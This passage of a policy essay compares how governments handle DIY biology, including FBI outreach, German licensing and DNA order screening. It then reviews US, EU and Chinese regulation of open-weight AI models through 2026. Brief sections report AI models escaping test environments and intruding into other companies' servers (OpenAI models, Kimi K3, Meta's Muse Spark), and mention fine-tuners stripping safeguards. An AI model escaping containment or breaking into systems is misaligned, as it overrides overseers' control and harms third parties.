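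In 2012 the FBI invited DIY biologists to a three-day meeting in Walnut Creek, California, and paid their fares. Agents testified that they worked for the "new FBI". Scroggins's *DIYbio and the “New FBI”* compares their fervour to that of an evangelical church. In this account, the old FBI broke down doors, while the new one gathered intelligence and wanted to know people before anything went wrong. The agents' main example was the flying lessons that September 11 hijackers had taken in the United States, because an instructor who knew an agent might have telephoned him.

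Home biologists had no rich sponsor of their own, so these meetings gave people from different cities one of their few chances to talk in person. By bringing them together, the FBI was helping to build the network it wanted to watch. Attendees compared notes on landlords, insurance, and how to work with the FBI or around it.

### Whether members reported anything useful

The interviewer from West Point asked You whether any leads had come out of the DIY laboratories, and he replied, "There have been no identified threats." The interview took place some time after December 2016, and by then the FBI had been in contact with DIY biologists for most of a decade.

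You did claim other benefits. He said DIY biologists had told the FBI where the technology was heading, which helped it prepare, and that scientists had warned it about gene editing more than two years earlier. He also said that outreach to science as a whole had produced reports of suspicious activity, and very fast reports of possible crimes, but he gave no numbers or examples. He ran the programme and had reason to present it well, so his admission about threats is more persuasive than his other claims. There is no public evidence that a hobbyist's tip has ever stopped a biological attack.

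That is a weak argument against liaison, because there may have been nothing to report. Suppose one person in 10,000 wanted to commit mass murder, an invented figure that is probably too high. A scene of 5,000 people would then have a 61% chance of containing no such person (0.9999^5,000).

Megan Palmer, a Stanford researcher, told Motherboard that no "triggering event" had yet tested the relationship between the FBI and home biologists, such as an outbreak for which people suspected biologists or a discovery that the FBI had been monitoring them too closely. Either could destroy the trust the system depends on. Her caution is worth taking seriously because she was sympathetic to the FBI, which had helped to support a fellowship programme she directed.

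### The European objection

Some European DIY biologists did not want to take part, objecting that the FBI was asking hobbyists to spy on fellow citizens because of an imaginary threat.

The first half of the complaint is partly right. A neighbourhood watch does ask people to watch their neighbours, and the FBI also used what it heard to forecast where the technology was going, which most people would call intelligence work. But the agents gave their names, said what they wanted and left members free to ignore them. Britain's approach was arguably closer to spying. A British regulator told Eireiner (2025, *Envisioning grassroots science*) that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates laboratories, had only sporadic contact with the scene and gathered covert "intelligence" about it.

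On the second half, You's answer about threats supports the Europeans' view, at least for that decade. He said that amateurs had limited capabilities and argued that the FBI should build relationships with them before this changed. That was a sensible reason for modest outreach, but it would not have justified informers or raids, and the Europeans were right to worry that a police agency might not stop at outreach.

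### Germany's warning

Germany relied on licensing. Its Genetic Engineering Act requires anyone who creates or works with genetically modified organisms to do so in a registered laboratory under a qualified project leader. By 2016 companies in North America were selling cheap kits online that let beginners alter harmless bacteria. German officials met that November to discuss the kits, according to Gizmodo, and on 25 January 2017 the federal government published a warning.

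According to *„Do-it-yourself“ Biologie*, a notice from Lower Saxony's state inspectorate (Gewerbeaufsicht Niedersachsen), using such a kit outside a registered laboratory risks a fine of up to €50,000. If modified organisms escape, the user could go to prison for up to three years.

Two months after the federal warning, Bavarian officials announced that they had tested two kits from The ODIN, an American company, and found bacteria that can cause disease, some of them resistant to several antibiotics. The company had described the contents as harmless. In *Risk related to the use of ‘do-it-yourself’ CRISPR-associated gene engineering kit* (2017), the European Union's disease agency, ECDC, judged the risk of infection to healthy users to be low and the wider risk to public health very low. Germany restricted imports of the kit.

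The contamination was a good reason to act against a carelessly made product, but it had little to do with genetic engineering. Officials had also threatened users with prison before announcing the contamination. Josiah Zayner, who runs The ODIN, told Gizmodo he feared the German "mentality" would spread to other countries.

German hobbyists mostly accepted the rules. For *Make your own laboratory* (2025), Eireiner interviewed eight German, eight Canadian and seven British hobbyists between 2020 and 2022. The Germans often said they did not need genetic modification because there was plenty to do with mushrooms, farming or home-made equipment. They complained about cost. One organiser said that a group trying to open a shared space soon faced "thousands of regulatory requirements", while much of the scene's activity took place at home. Groups also met in parks, pubs and basements, and organised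 online.

This may be a mild form of displacement, in which a rule that makes shared laboratories expensive encourages people to work where nobody else can see them, even if their work is legal. German hobbyists also had little contact with officials, although several wanted more. One asked Eireiner for the name of anybody at a ministry who dealt with biosecurity.

### Britain, Canada and the United States

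Britain also licenses the premises. Genetic modification is legal only at a site that has notified the HSE, under regulations last replaced in 2014. In 2022 only two community laboratories, in London and Cambridge, had done so. After Britain left the European Union, an HSE policy official spent an evening at one laboratory to see whether new legislation needed to mention DIY biology. The organiser recalled that the official left "not scared". The HSE later said it planned no changes.

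Canada went furthest in building friendly relations with its hobbyists. Its regulators presume that DIY biology is safe unless shown otherwise, though community laboratories must meet the same requirements as academic ones. The Public Health Agency of Canada hosted national summits for DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020. One participant thought the agency had called the first because it needed to "get a handle on" unregulated laboratories and work out how much of a threat they were. The people Eireiner interviewed praised the agency highly, and many had met their collaborators at the summits. A health agency may find it easier than the FBI to build such relations because it does not arrest people.

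In the United States, people can use the kits at home without a registered laboratory. Renewable Carbon's *Biokits with Do-It-Yourself genetic engineering could involve a criminal act* explains that North American rules treat them as harmless to people and the environment. Officials there worried more about hobbyists who experimented on themselves. After two companies posted videos of people taking DNA made in their laboratories, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in late 2017 that selling gene therapies for self-administration was illegal. Both companies, one of them The ODIN, said they would keep offering DNA-altering materials to the public, according to MIT Technology Review's *Biohackers Disregard FDA Warning on DIY Gene Therapy* (2017).

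California then passed what its sponsor called the first American law to regulate CRISPR, the gene-editing tool in many of the kits. The California Legislature's *Gene therapy kits* (2019) requires sellers of such kits to state on their website and on the package that the product is not for self-administration. It does not ban kits or home laboratories. The preamble also raises the much larger fear that amateurs could create something dangerous, and mentions that research teams have recreated extinct viruses, but a warning label does not address that danger. The label may not do much for self-experimenters either, since Regalado, in *Don’t change your DNA at home, says America’s first CRISPR law*, doubted that any kit covered by the law existed.

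| Country | Genetic modification at home | Official contact with the scene | State of the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Illegal outside a registered laboratory | Sporadic or none | Active, often online or in temporary spaces |
| Britain | Illegal outside a notified site | Sporadic, mostly through third parties | Fewer laboratories since 2016–17 |
| Canada | Home laboratories common | National summits, regular contact | Some closures; membership recovering in 2022 |
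| United States | Allowed with harmless kits | FBI coordinators in every field office | Many well-established laboratories |

### Why British laboratories closed

British DIY biology peaked around 2016–17, a period one member called the "height of the community biology craze". Laboratories had opened in London, Manchester, Nottingham, Edinburgh and elsewhere. Several then closed or became inactive, and by 2022 Britain had fewer laboratories than Germany or Canada. If regulation caused the decline, it would be a rare case of rules shrinking a hobby without a crackdown.

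The timing offers little support for that theory. The 2014 regulations were already in force when the scene was at its largest, and nobody Eireiner interviewed described a later tightening. The comparison with Germany does not support it either, since German rules are at least as strict and the German scene kept growing. In Canada, where regulators are among the friendliest anywhere, a community laboratory in Montreal closed in 2022 and a group in Toronto seems to have gone dormant.

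Organisers blamed the decline on money, and all agreed that financial sustainability was their greatest problem. Rents rose, and some groups had to move. Start-up companies paid higher fees than hobbyists but expected volunteers to help with their projects. The volunteers had day jobs, and there were never enough of them to train beginners. Covid then cut membership and income, but it arrived about three years after the peak, so it cannot have started the decline. Some organisers thought the fashion had passed. The Manchester laboratory gave up biology because other opportunities had come along.

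One organiser said that no British policy had been a barrier to their laboratory, and praised the HSE's guidance as more detailed than anything in the United States. The same organiser said that the barriers to genetic modification were "very, very, very high", because nobody could start at home as some Americans do. Both statements can be true, because a laboratory that has already notified the HSE can work within the rules, but a beginner without one cannot do genetic modification, the most popular kind of experiment.

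The rules therefore probably contributed to the closures by limiting newcomers, who might have started at home and later replaced departing volunteers. They also added costs and paperwork for groups that had little money. But rent, exhaustion and fading novelty explain more of the closures. This conclusion rests on only seven British interviews, mostly with well-connected people, and the sample would have missed anyone who read the regulations in 2015 and chose a different hobby.

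### Where the members went

Hardly anyone has followed up the people who left. Most of the British hobbyists had science degrees, and many had jobs in universities or industry that gave them access to other laboratories, though not for their own projects. Surviving groups discussed moving into a general workshop to share the rent, or organising online. In Germany, a laboratory that closed in Eberswalde passed some of its equipment to another in Potsdam.

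American members also became harder to find, though there had been no crackdown. Randall (2026), who co-founded a community laboratory in Durham, North Carolina, wrote to the DIYbio mailing list in May 2026 that the movement had not died but "just went local". His laboratory had eight or nine active members, two recent grants and a spin-off company in agricultural biotechnology. Its members talked mostly to one another, and he suspected that some had never heard of the mailing list.

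There is no sign that people went underground to do something dangerous. This is weak reassurance, because those who work alone at home are the least likely to answer a researcher's questions. In Britain, Eireiner found a number of "zombie spaces", groups whose web pages stayed up after the organisers had stopped replying. Newcomers and regulators wrote to them and got no answer. Liaison requires a contact who replies, and a scene that is short of volunteers may lose that person long before its last member leaves.

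### How large and how skilled the scene is

Nobody has a count of DIY biologists. The main DIYbio mailing list had more than 5,100 subscribers in 2022, many of them presumably inactive. An online directory lists 64 community laboratories worldwide. When Covid began, a programme to develop cheap tools against it attracted more than 4,000 people, though some may not have been DIY biologists.

The best data on training come from a survey that Eireiner ran in 2021 through social media, mailing lists and local groups. Of the 152 people in the final sample, 92% had at least some college education, and 76% held or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences. People who answer long surveys are likely to be keener and better educated than other hobbyists, but her interviews also gave the impression that most had studied biology formally.

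The best argument that the scene is a growing risk rests on their skills. Past attackers often failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, and a community laboratory is one of the few places outside an institution where a beginner can acquire it from trained people. A British organiser had seen many beginners learn a standard technique in an afternoon and get great results. Equipment is getting cheaper, and AI systems may supply some of the coaching that volunteers lack the time to give. In 2026 the authorities found an illegal laboratory in a house in Las Vegas, so the practical obstacles to equipping a home can be overcome. Biology also leaves less room for learning from mistakes than rocketry did, because an organism that spreads can kill people far from where it was released.

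But the argument is mostly about the technology's future. The organisers complain mainly that they cannot train people well, because a hobbyist who comes in on Thursday evenings does not get the apprenticeship that a full-time laboratory worker does. German laboratories work at the lowest biosafety level, and their organisers did not want to go higher. One Canadian conceded that, apart from some education and home-made equipment, there was "not too much to show for it". A member with a biology degree learned the relevant skills at university and would keep them even if every community laboratory closed.

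On present evidence, home biologists do not have the capability to cause a catastrophe. Some might get closer to it as the tools improve, and so might the far larger number of people with the same training who have never visited a community laboratory. That favours a control that reaches both groups.

### Checking orders for DNA

Much modern biology depends on companies that make DNA to order. Before filling an order, a supplier can screen it by checking whether the requested sequence is potentially dangerous and who the customer is. Screening is biology's closest equivalent to the controls on fissile material, but it is looser because most of the field's materials and equipment have ordinary uses.

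Synthetic DNA screening began as a voluntary industry practice. A 2024 US framework would have made it a condition of federal research funding in 2025, but a presidential order that May paused the framework. On 5 November 2026 the government published a replacement. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers, which must check both customers and orders. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, the requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, or by October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told reporters that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress.

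The policy works through research grants, so it does not bind hobbyists who spend their own money. Whether their orders are screened still depends on the supplier. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend the system to all customers and says the necessary text already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry backing for binding rules among the reasons the idea has gained support in both parties.

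Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and member governments. Hopkins thinks American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American laboratories.

Screening, like other controls on materials, can reach university scientists and lone plotters as well as club members. It may not work for longer than the methamphetamine controls did.

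Screening affects hobbyists mainly through the check on the customer. A university has a purchasing office and a known address, while an amateur may have only a name and a credit card. If suppliers turn away everyone without an institution, screening will in effect become a licence that few amateurs can get. Biosecurity groups say they want to avoid this. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder in the field. By 2030 it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, while DNA stays cheap and easy to get for legitimate buyers.

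Community laboratories could help suppliers tell which amateurs are legitimate. British members told Eireiner that their laboratory could obtain materials that no one would deliver to their homes. This difference gives hobbyists a practical reason to join a shared laboratory, where other people can see what they are doing.

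## Government decisions on releasing open-weight AI, 2023 to December 2026

Unlike a company that makes DNA to order, a company that publishes an AI model's weights can't refuse individual users afterwards, because people can copy the file from one another. Governments that worry about open-weight models have therefore focused mainly on developers and on the period before release. In nearly four years, they have threatened and drafted many restrictions but imposed very few.

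### From LLaMA to the California veto

In February 2023 Meta announced the LLaMA language models and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating, and hobbyists were soon running the models on laptops.

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They criticised the company for releasing a model as powerful as Llama with so few protections and asked how it had assessed the risks. The letter had no legal force, and in July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Stricter ideas were taken seriously in Washington at the time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that in 2023 OpenAI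 openly supported requiring licences for the most powerful models.

President Biden ordered a study of open weights in October 2023. In July 2024, the Commerce Department agency that carried it out advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence about the risks and be ready to restrict later models if the evidence justified it. The agency looked at marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. That was the right comparison, but the advice depended on someone monitoring the risks, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

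California came closest to a binding rule when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A fast home graphics card doing 10^14 operations a second would need about 32,000 years to do that many, so the bill would not have affected people training models at home. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that a model did not help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They would also have had to be able to shut the model down, though an amendment limited this to copies under their own control.

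The duty of care was the harder part for developers of open-weight models. It covered modified copies, so a developer had to consider how others might alter a model before releasing its weights. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) pointed out that Llama 3, one of the strongest open models at the time, came from a Californian company, while the other leading ones were Chinese. California could have enforced its law much more easily against Meta than against Alibaba.

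Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) attributes the defeat to criticism that such rules would harm innovation, a concern Newsom also mentioned. The paper proposes nearly the opposite rule, requiring the big laboratories to publish small versions of their secret models.

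A year later California enacted a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It applies whether or not they release their models' weights, but it gives the state no general power to stop a release.

### An export rule that spared published weights

In January 2025, during Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on model weights for the first time. The rule, which was mostly about advanced chips, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved nothing.

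The exemption meant that a company might need a licence to export weights it kept private, but not weights it had published. Licensing can help keep weights secret only until they are published. Export law had also left most published information unrestricted for decades, which is why Zimmermann's supporters could carry PGP abroad as a book.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

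In late January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model, Senator Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Offenders would have faced up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Congress has not passed the bill. It did not specify how it applied to downloads, but downloading a file from a Chinese company is plausibly an import, so hobbyists who did so might have committed a felony. Even the encryption rules of the 1990s had let Americans import encryption freely.

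The administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models. But according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List that same year. Foreign parties on the list need a licence to receive American goods and technology.

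### Kimi K3 and the accusation of copying

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the world's largest open-weight model. Even sceptical observers thought it roughly matched the best public models from the start of the year, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026).

Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. He said Moonshot had used a platform designed to avoid detection and had reached export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand.

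Anthropic had already disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That makes the accusation more plausible but does not show how much of K3's ability came from Fable.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that week that "open source is not open season on American IP". He said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible for distillation that amounted to theft.

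Both officials complained about copying and evasion, and their accusations would have been the same if K3 had been harmless. As with PGP, the government's stated grievance had little to do with amateurs becoming dangerous, although a penalty on Moonshot could have affected every amateur who used its model.

### What sanctions could do to a free file

Probably neither of Bessent's threats could have kept K3 off home computers. SiliconANGLE writes that an Entity List designation would in effect have stopped American companies from using the Chinese models without a licence. Stout, a critic of export controls, disagrees, and his reading of the law is more convincing. The list restricts what Americans send to a listed company but does not stop them from downloading what the company has published, and freely published software generally falls outside the export rules anyway.

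Treasury sanctions would have blocked payments to Moonshot more easily than the distribution of K3. Americans would probably have had to stop paying Moonshot to run K3 on its servers. But a ban on the K3 file would have conflicted with an exemption for "informational materials" in the emergency powers law that most sanctions rely on. Courts used that exemption in 2020 to block parts of the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The Treasury had also lost in court over Tornado Cash, because nobody owned or controlled the programs it had tried to sanction. Moonshot is a company, so it would have been a much easier target.

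Commerce can also prohibit dealings in foreign technology that it considers a security risk, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Stout notes that this power, too, applies to transactions, services and distribution channels. It could frighten a hosting platform into removing K3, which would make the model harder to find, but people who already had copies would keep them.

A vague threat may affect companies more than a formal ban. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, predicted that the administration might create diffuse "regulatory risk" around Chinese models. A bank's lawyers would take that risk seriously, but a hobbyist probably wouldn't notice it. The administration does not appear to have carried out either threat against Moonshot.

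### The industry letter and Anthropic's answer

On 24 July a large part of the American technology industry published a joint letter defending open weights. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, organised the letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes the final list of more than 200 signatories. Among them are Amazon, Meta and Hugging Face, the main hosting platform for open models. Ollama and LM Studio, whose software many hobbyists use to run models at home, also signed.

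The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control after release and modified copies are hard to trace. They still opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks also need capable models and that outsiders can examine an open model for flaws. They wanted the government to deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules and to leave ordinary distillation alone.

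Recent events gave them some support. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that its closed models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. But researchers also reported that K3, an open model, had escaped its test environment, without breaking into anyone else's systems.

OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first but joined within days, according to Techdirt. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, whether open or closed.

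Techdirt's Mike Masnick replied that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that made open models good. His criticism is unfair to the testing proposal, which would also apply to Anthropic's own products. It is stronger against the controls on chips and distillation, which would mostly hold back Anthropic's competitors. The signatories had interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people run models.

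### A federal review that leaves out open models

During this argument, the White House was designing a review of new models. On 2 June 2026 Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to advanced models before release (Lewis Brisbois, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*). Officials described the details to companies on 4 August but did not publish them.

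People at those meetings told reporters that the review covered only closed models. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials at the same meetings said they were considering whether to add open models. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the government would have 30 days to examine a model, during which the developer would limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs. The framework also stated that it did not restrict open models once a developer had released them.

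Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. The White House testing framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the exclusion partly to the campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby for small technology companies. Officials described the framework eleven days after the letter, which is consistent with this explanation, but the White House has not publicly given its reasons.

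Excluding Chinese open-weight models from the review made little difference, because Moonshot was unlikely to give the American government an unreleased model for a month. Excluding American ones is harder to defend. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would exempt it from the review. A company can switch off a dangerous closed model if officials ask, but it can't recall published weights, so if only one kind of model is reviewed before release, it should be open-weight models.

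The administration later reached a separate accord with the leading developers. On 3 December its AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and work on control standards and board reviews is due in January. Meta and Nvidia publish weights, so auditors may examine some open models, but only because those two companies agreed to it.

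### Bills that would let the government block a release

Since June 2026, members of Congress and one AI company have made several proposals for mandatory rules, none of which is law. Most would let the government stop a developer from releasing a model.

The FRONTIER Act began in June as a differently named discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, added a minimum revenue for developers, and set penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft's defined terms, listed in Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, include "model weight" and two kinds of modification but no separate category for open-weight models. A large American company that published its weights would therefore probably have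 had the same duties as one that kept them secret. Hobbyists and most start-ups would have been too small for the draft to cover.

The June draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing frontier models, including any conditions on their release, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The sponsors introduced the bill in July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The new version would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

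In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill of their own. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough for the bill to cover, and all three keep their best models closed.

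Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October, would make it much harder to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a catastrophic risk. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) gives the threshold as death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would not have to defer to the department, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Critics quoted in Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) point out that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm from not blocking the model.

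That one-sided test looks especially bad for open weights, because a release allowed by mistake can't be undone, while a developer who wins an appeal can still publish later. Anthropic might answer that courts are the proper place to decide on restrictions this severe, as they were for the *Progressive* article. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), but its promise mainly concerned the wording on state laws.

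Only one of these plans, Senator Maria Cantwell's, is known to mention open models directly. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released six principles on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that her plan would require federal standards to address open-source models, but she has not said how.

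### Whether the SAFE AI Act would license publication

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest proposal and one of the newest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November that includes safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described the Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The three released a full discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

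*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) only partly supports some critics' claim that the draft would require a licence to publish a model. In its description, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues use the word "licensing" only for a different bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, under which a developer could not release an advanced model until the government had approved it.

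Legally, if officials do nothing, a developer who needs a licence must wait, while one who faces only a blocking power can go ahead once the model has met the standards. In practice, a government test that a company must pass before publishing could work much like a licence, especially if officials are slow. Publishing weights would be external deployment on any ordinary reading, so the requirement would presumably apply to open models from companies within the bill's scope.

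The bill's liability rules could discourage open releases even if officials never blocked one. A developer would be liable for unintended actions its model took against other people. The developer of a closed model can monitor and correct such behaviour, but a company that had published its model's weights would have to accept the risk from copies it could not monitor, unless the final text treated those copies differently.

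An order blocking the release of open weights would also raise the constitutional question that the encryption cases left unsettled. The appeals court in Junger's case protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads weights for that purpose, so a developer's free-speech argument would be weaker, though researchers study weights and share their findings.

| Proposal | Power over a release | Would it reach open weights? | Status in early December 2026 |
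|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal review | 30-day examination, no formal veto reported | No, by reported definition | Final but unpublished |
| FRONTIER Act | Government could block | Probably, for large developers | Introduced in July, since revised |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Government could block, with appeal to a court | Unknown | Under negotiation when last reported |
| Anthropic draft | Commerce must win a court order | Unclear | Company revising it |
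| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Probably, for advanced models | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary could block | Probably, for frontier developers | Discussion draft |

All these bills will lapse if the present Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next one. Democrats will control that Congress, which improves the prospects of the stricter versions.

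Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency orders would come almost immediately. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so by the time the rest took effect, anyone could probably download a model as capable as the closed ones that had prompted the law.

Supporters of open weights are still lobbying. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for American developers who publish weights, arguing that Chinese laboratories have become the default choice worldwide. On 2 December the trade group Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

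### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, excuses developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence from most of the technical paperwork required for other general-purpose models. They still have to follow copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data.

That exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can tell a developer to withdraw a model from the European market and fine the developer if it refuses.

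The Act also covers foreign companies that offer models in Europe. If K3's training passed the threshold, Moonshot has these duties, although the Commission would find it much harder to collect a fine from a company in Beijing than from one with European offices. Somebody who runs a model at home for purely personal use has almost no duties under the Act.

China regulates public AI services more than the release of model weights. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer it to the public in mainland China. Those companies must control what their models produce, and many must register and pass a security assessment. The rules exempt research and development that does not serve the Chinese public, and do not require a licence to publish weights. Government plans have since promoted open-source AI, and Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open models. China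 has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but residents can download models from domestic sites.

A company publishing a very powerful model would therefore have binding duties in Europe, but would face federal scrutiny in the United States only if it volunteered. Chinese regulators would focus more on the chatbot it built for local customers than on the model itself.

### Bans on apps and official devices

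No government is known to have banned its population from downloading or running open-weight models in general. News reports about countries "banning DeepSeek" in early 2025 mostly described restrictions on government use. Australia barred the company's products from federal government devices, Texas and several other US states barred them from official devices, and Taiwan told its public agencies not to use them.

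Two countries took action against the DeepSeek app that went beyond official devices. Over concerns about what happened to users' information, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months. Neither order addressed people who run DeepSeek's weights on a home computer, which does not require sending messages to the company. Some governments have also acted against particular models, such as those built to produce child abuse images, but this does not restrict open weights as a whole.

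MacCarthy would go further and outlaw models that fail a safety assessment, enforcing the ban through hosting platforms and cloud companies. No US bill under discussion is known to make it a crime for a private person to keep such a model. An American hobbyist who downloaded Kimi K3 in July could still legally run it in December. The proposals in Congress would mainly affect which models American companies publish next.

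## Fine-tuning communities and the rules that reach them

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it and publish the result, and thousands of people do. They want a model that writes in a less widely spoken language, draws in a particular style, plays a character in a game or runs faster on an old computer. Some of them work for companies or universities, and the rest are hobbyists, though nobody has counted how many.

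### Who shares models, and where

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, along with 1.5 million "Spaces", small web pages where visitors can try a model without installing anything. Civitai, a smaller site, specialises in image models. Both sites let people publish their work and discuss other people's.

Most fine-tuners start from a base model trained by a large developer. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 1.86 million Hugging Face models into family trees and found sprawling lineages that vary widely in size. Some people modify models that others have already modified. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models that had undergone at least two rounds of modification.

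Models are often poorly documented. About half of those collected for *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) had no label for the type of task they were meant to do. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models that found training data disclosed for only 14% and a licence specified for 32%. Regulators and the platform's own staff often can't tell from a model's page what the model does or where it came from.

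Fine-tuning communities depend on a few hosting platforms, on base models that no hobbyist could afford to train, and on hardware. A good home computer can handle small models but not the largest. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 45 of the best home graphics cards. Anyone who wants to fine-tune a model that size will almost certainly have to rent computers from a cloud company, which will know who is paying.

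Besides removing a model's safeguards on purpose, fine-tuners sometimes weaken them by accident, as *Beyond the Binary* warns.

### Sexual images of real people

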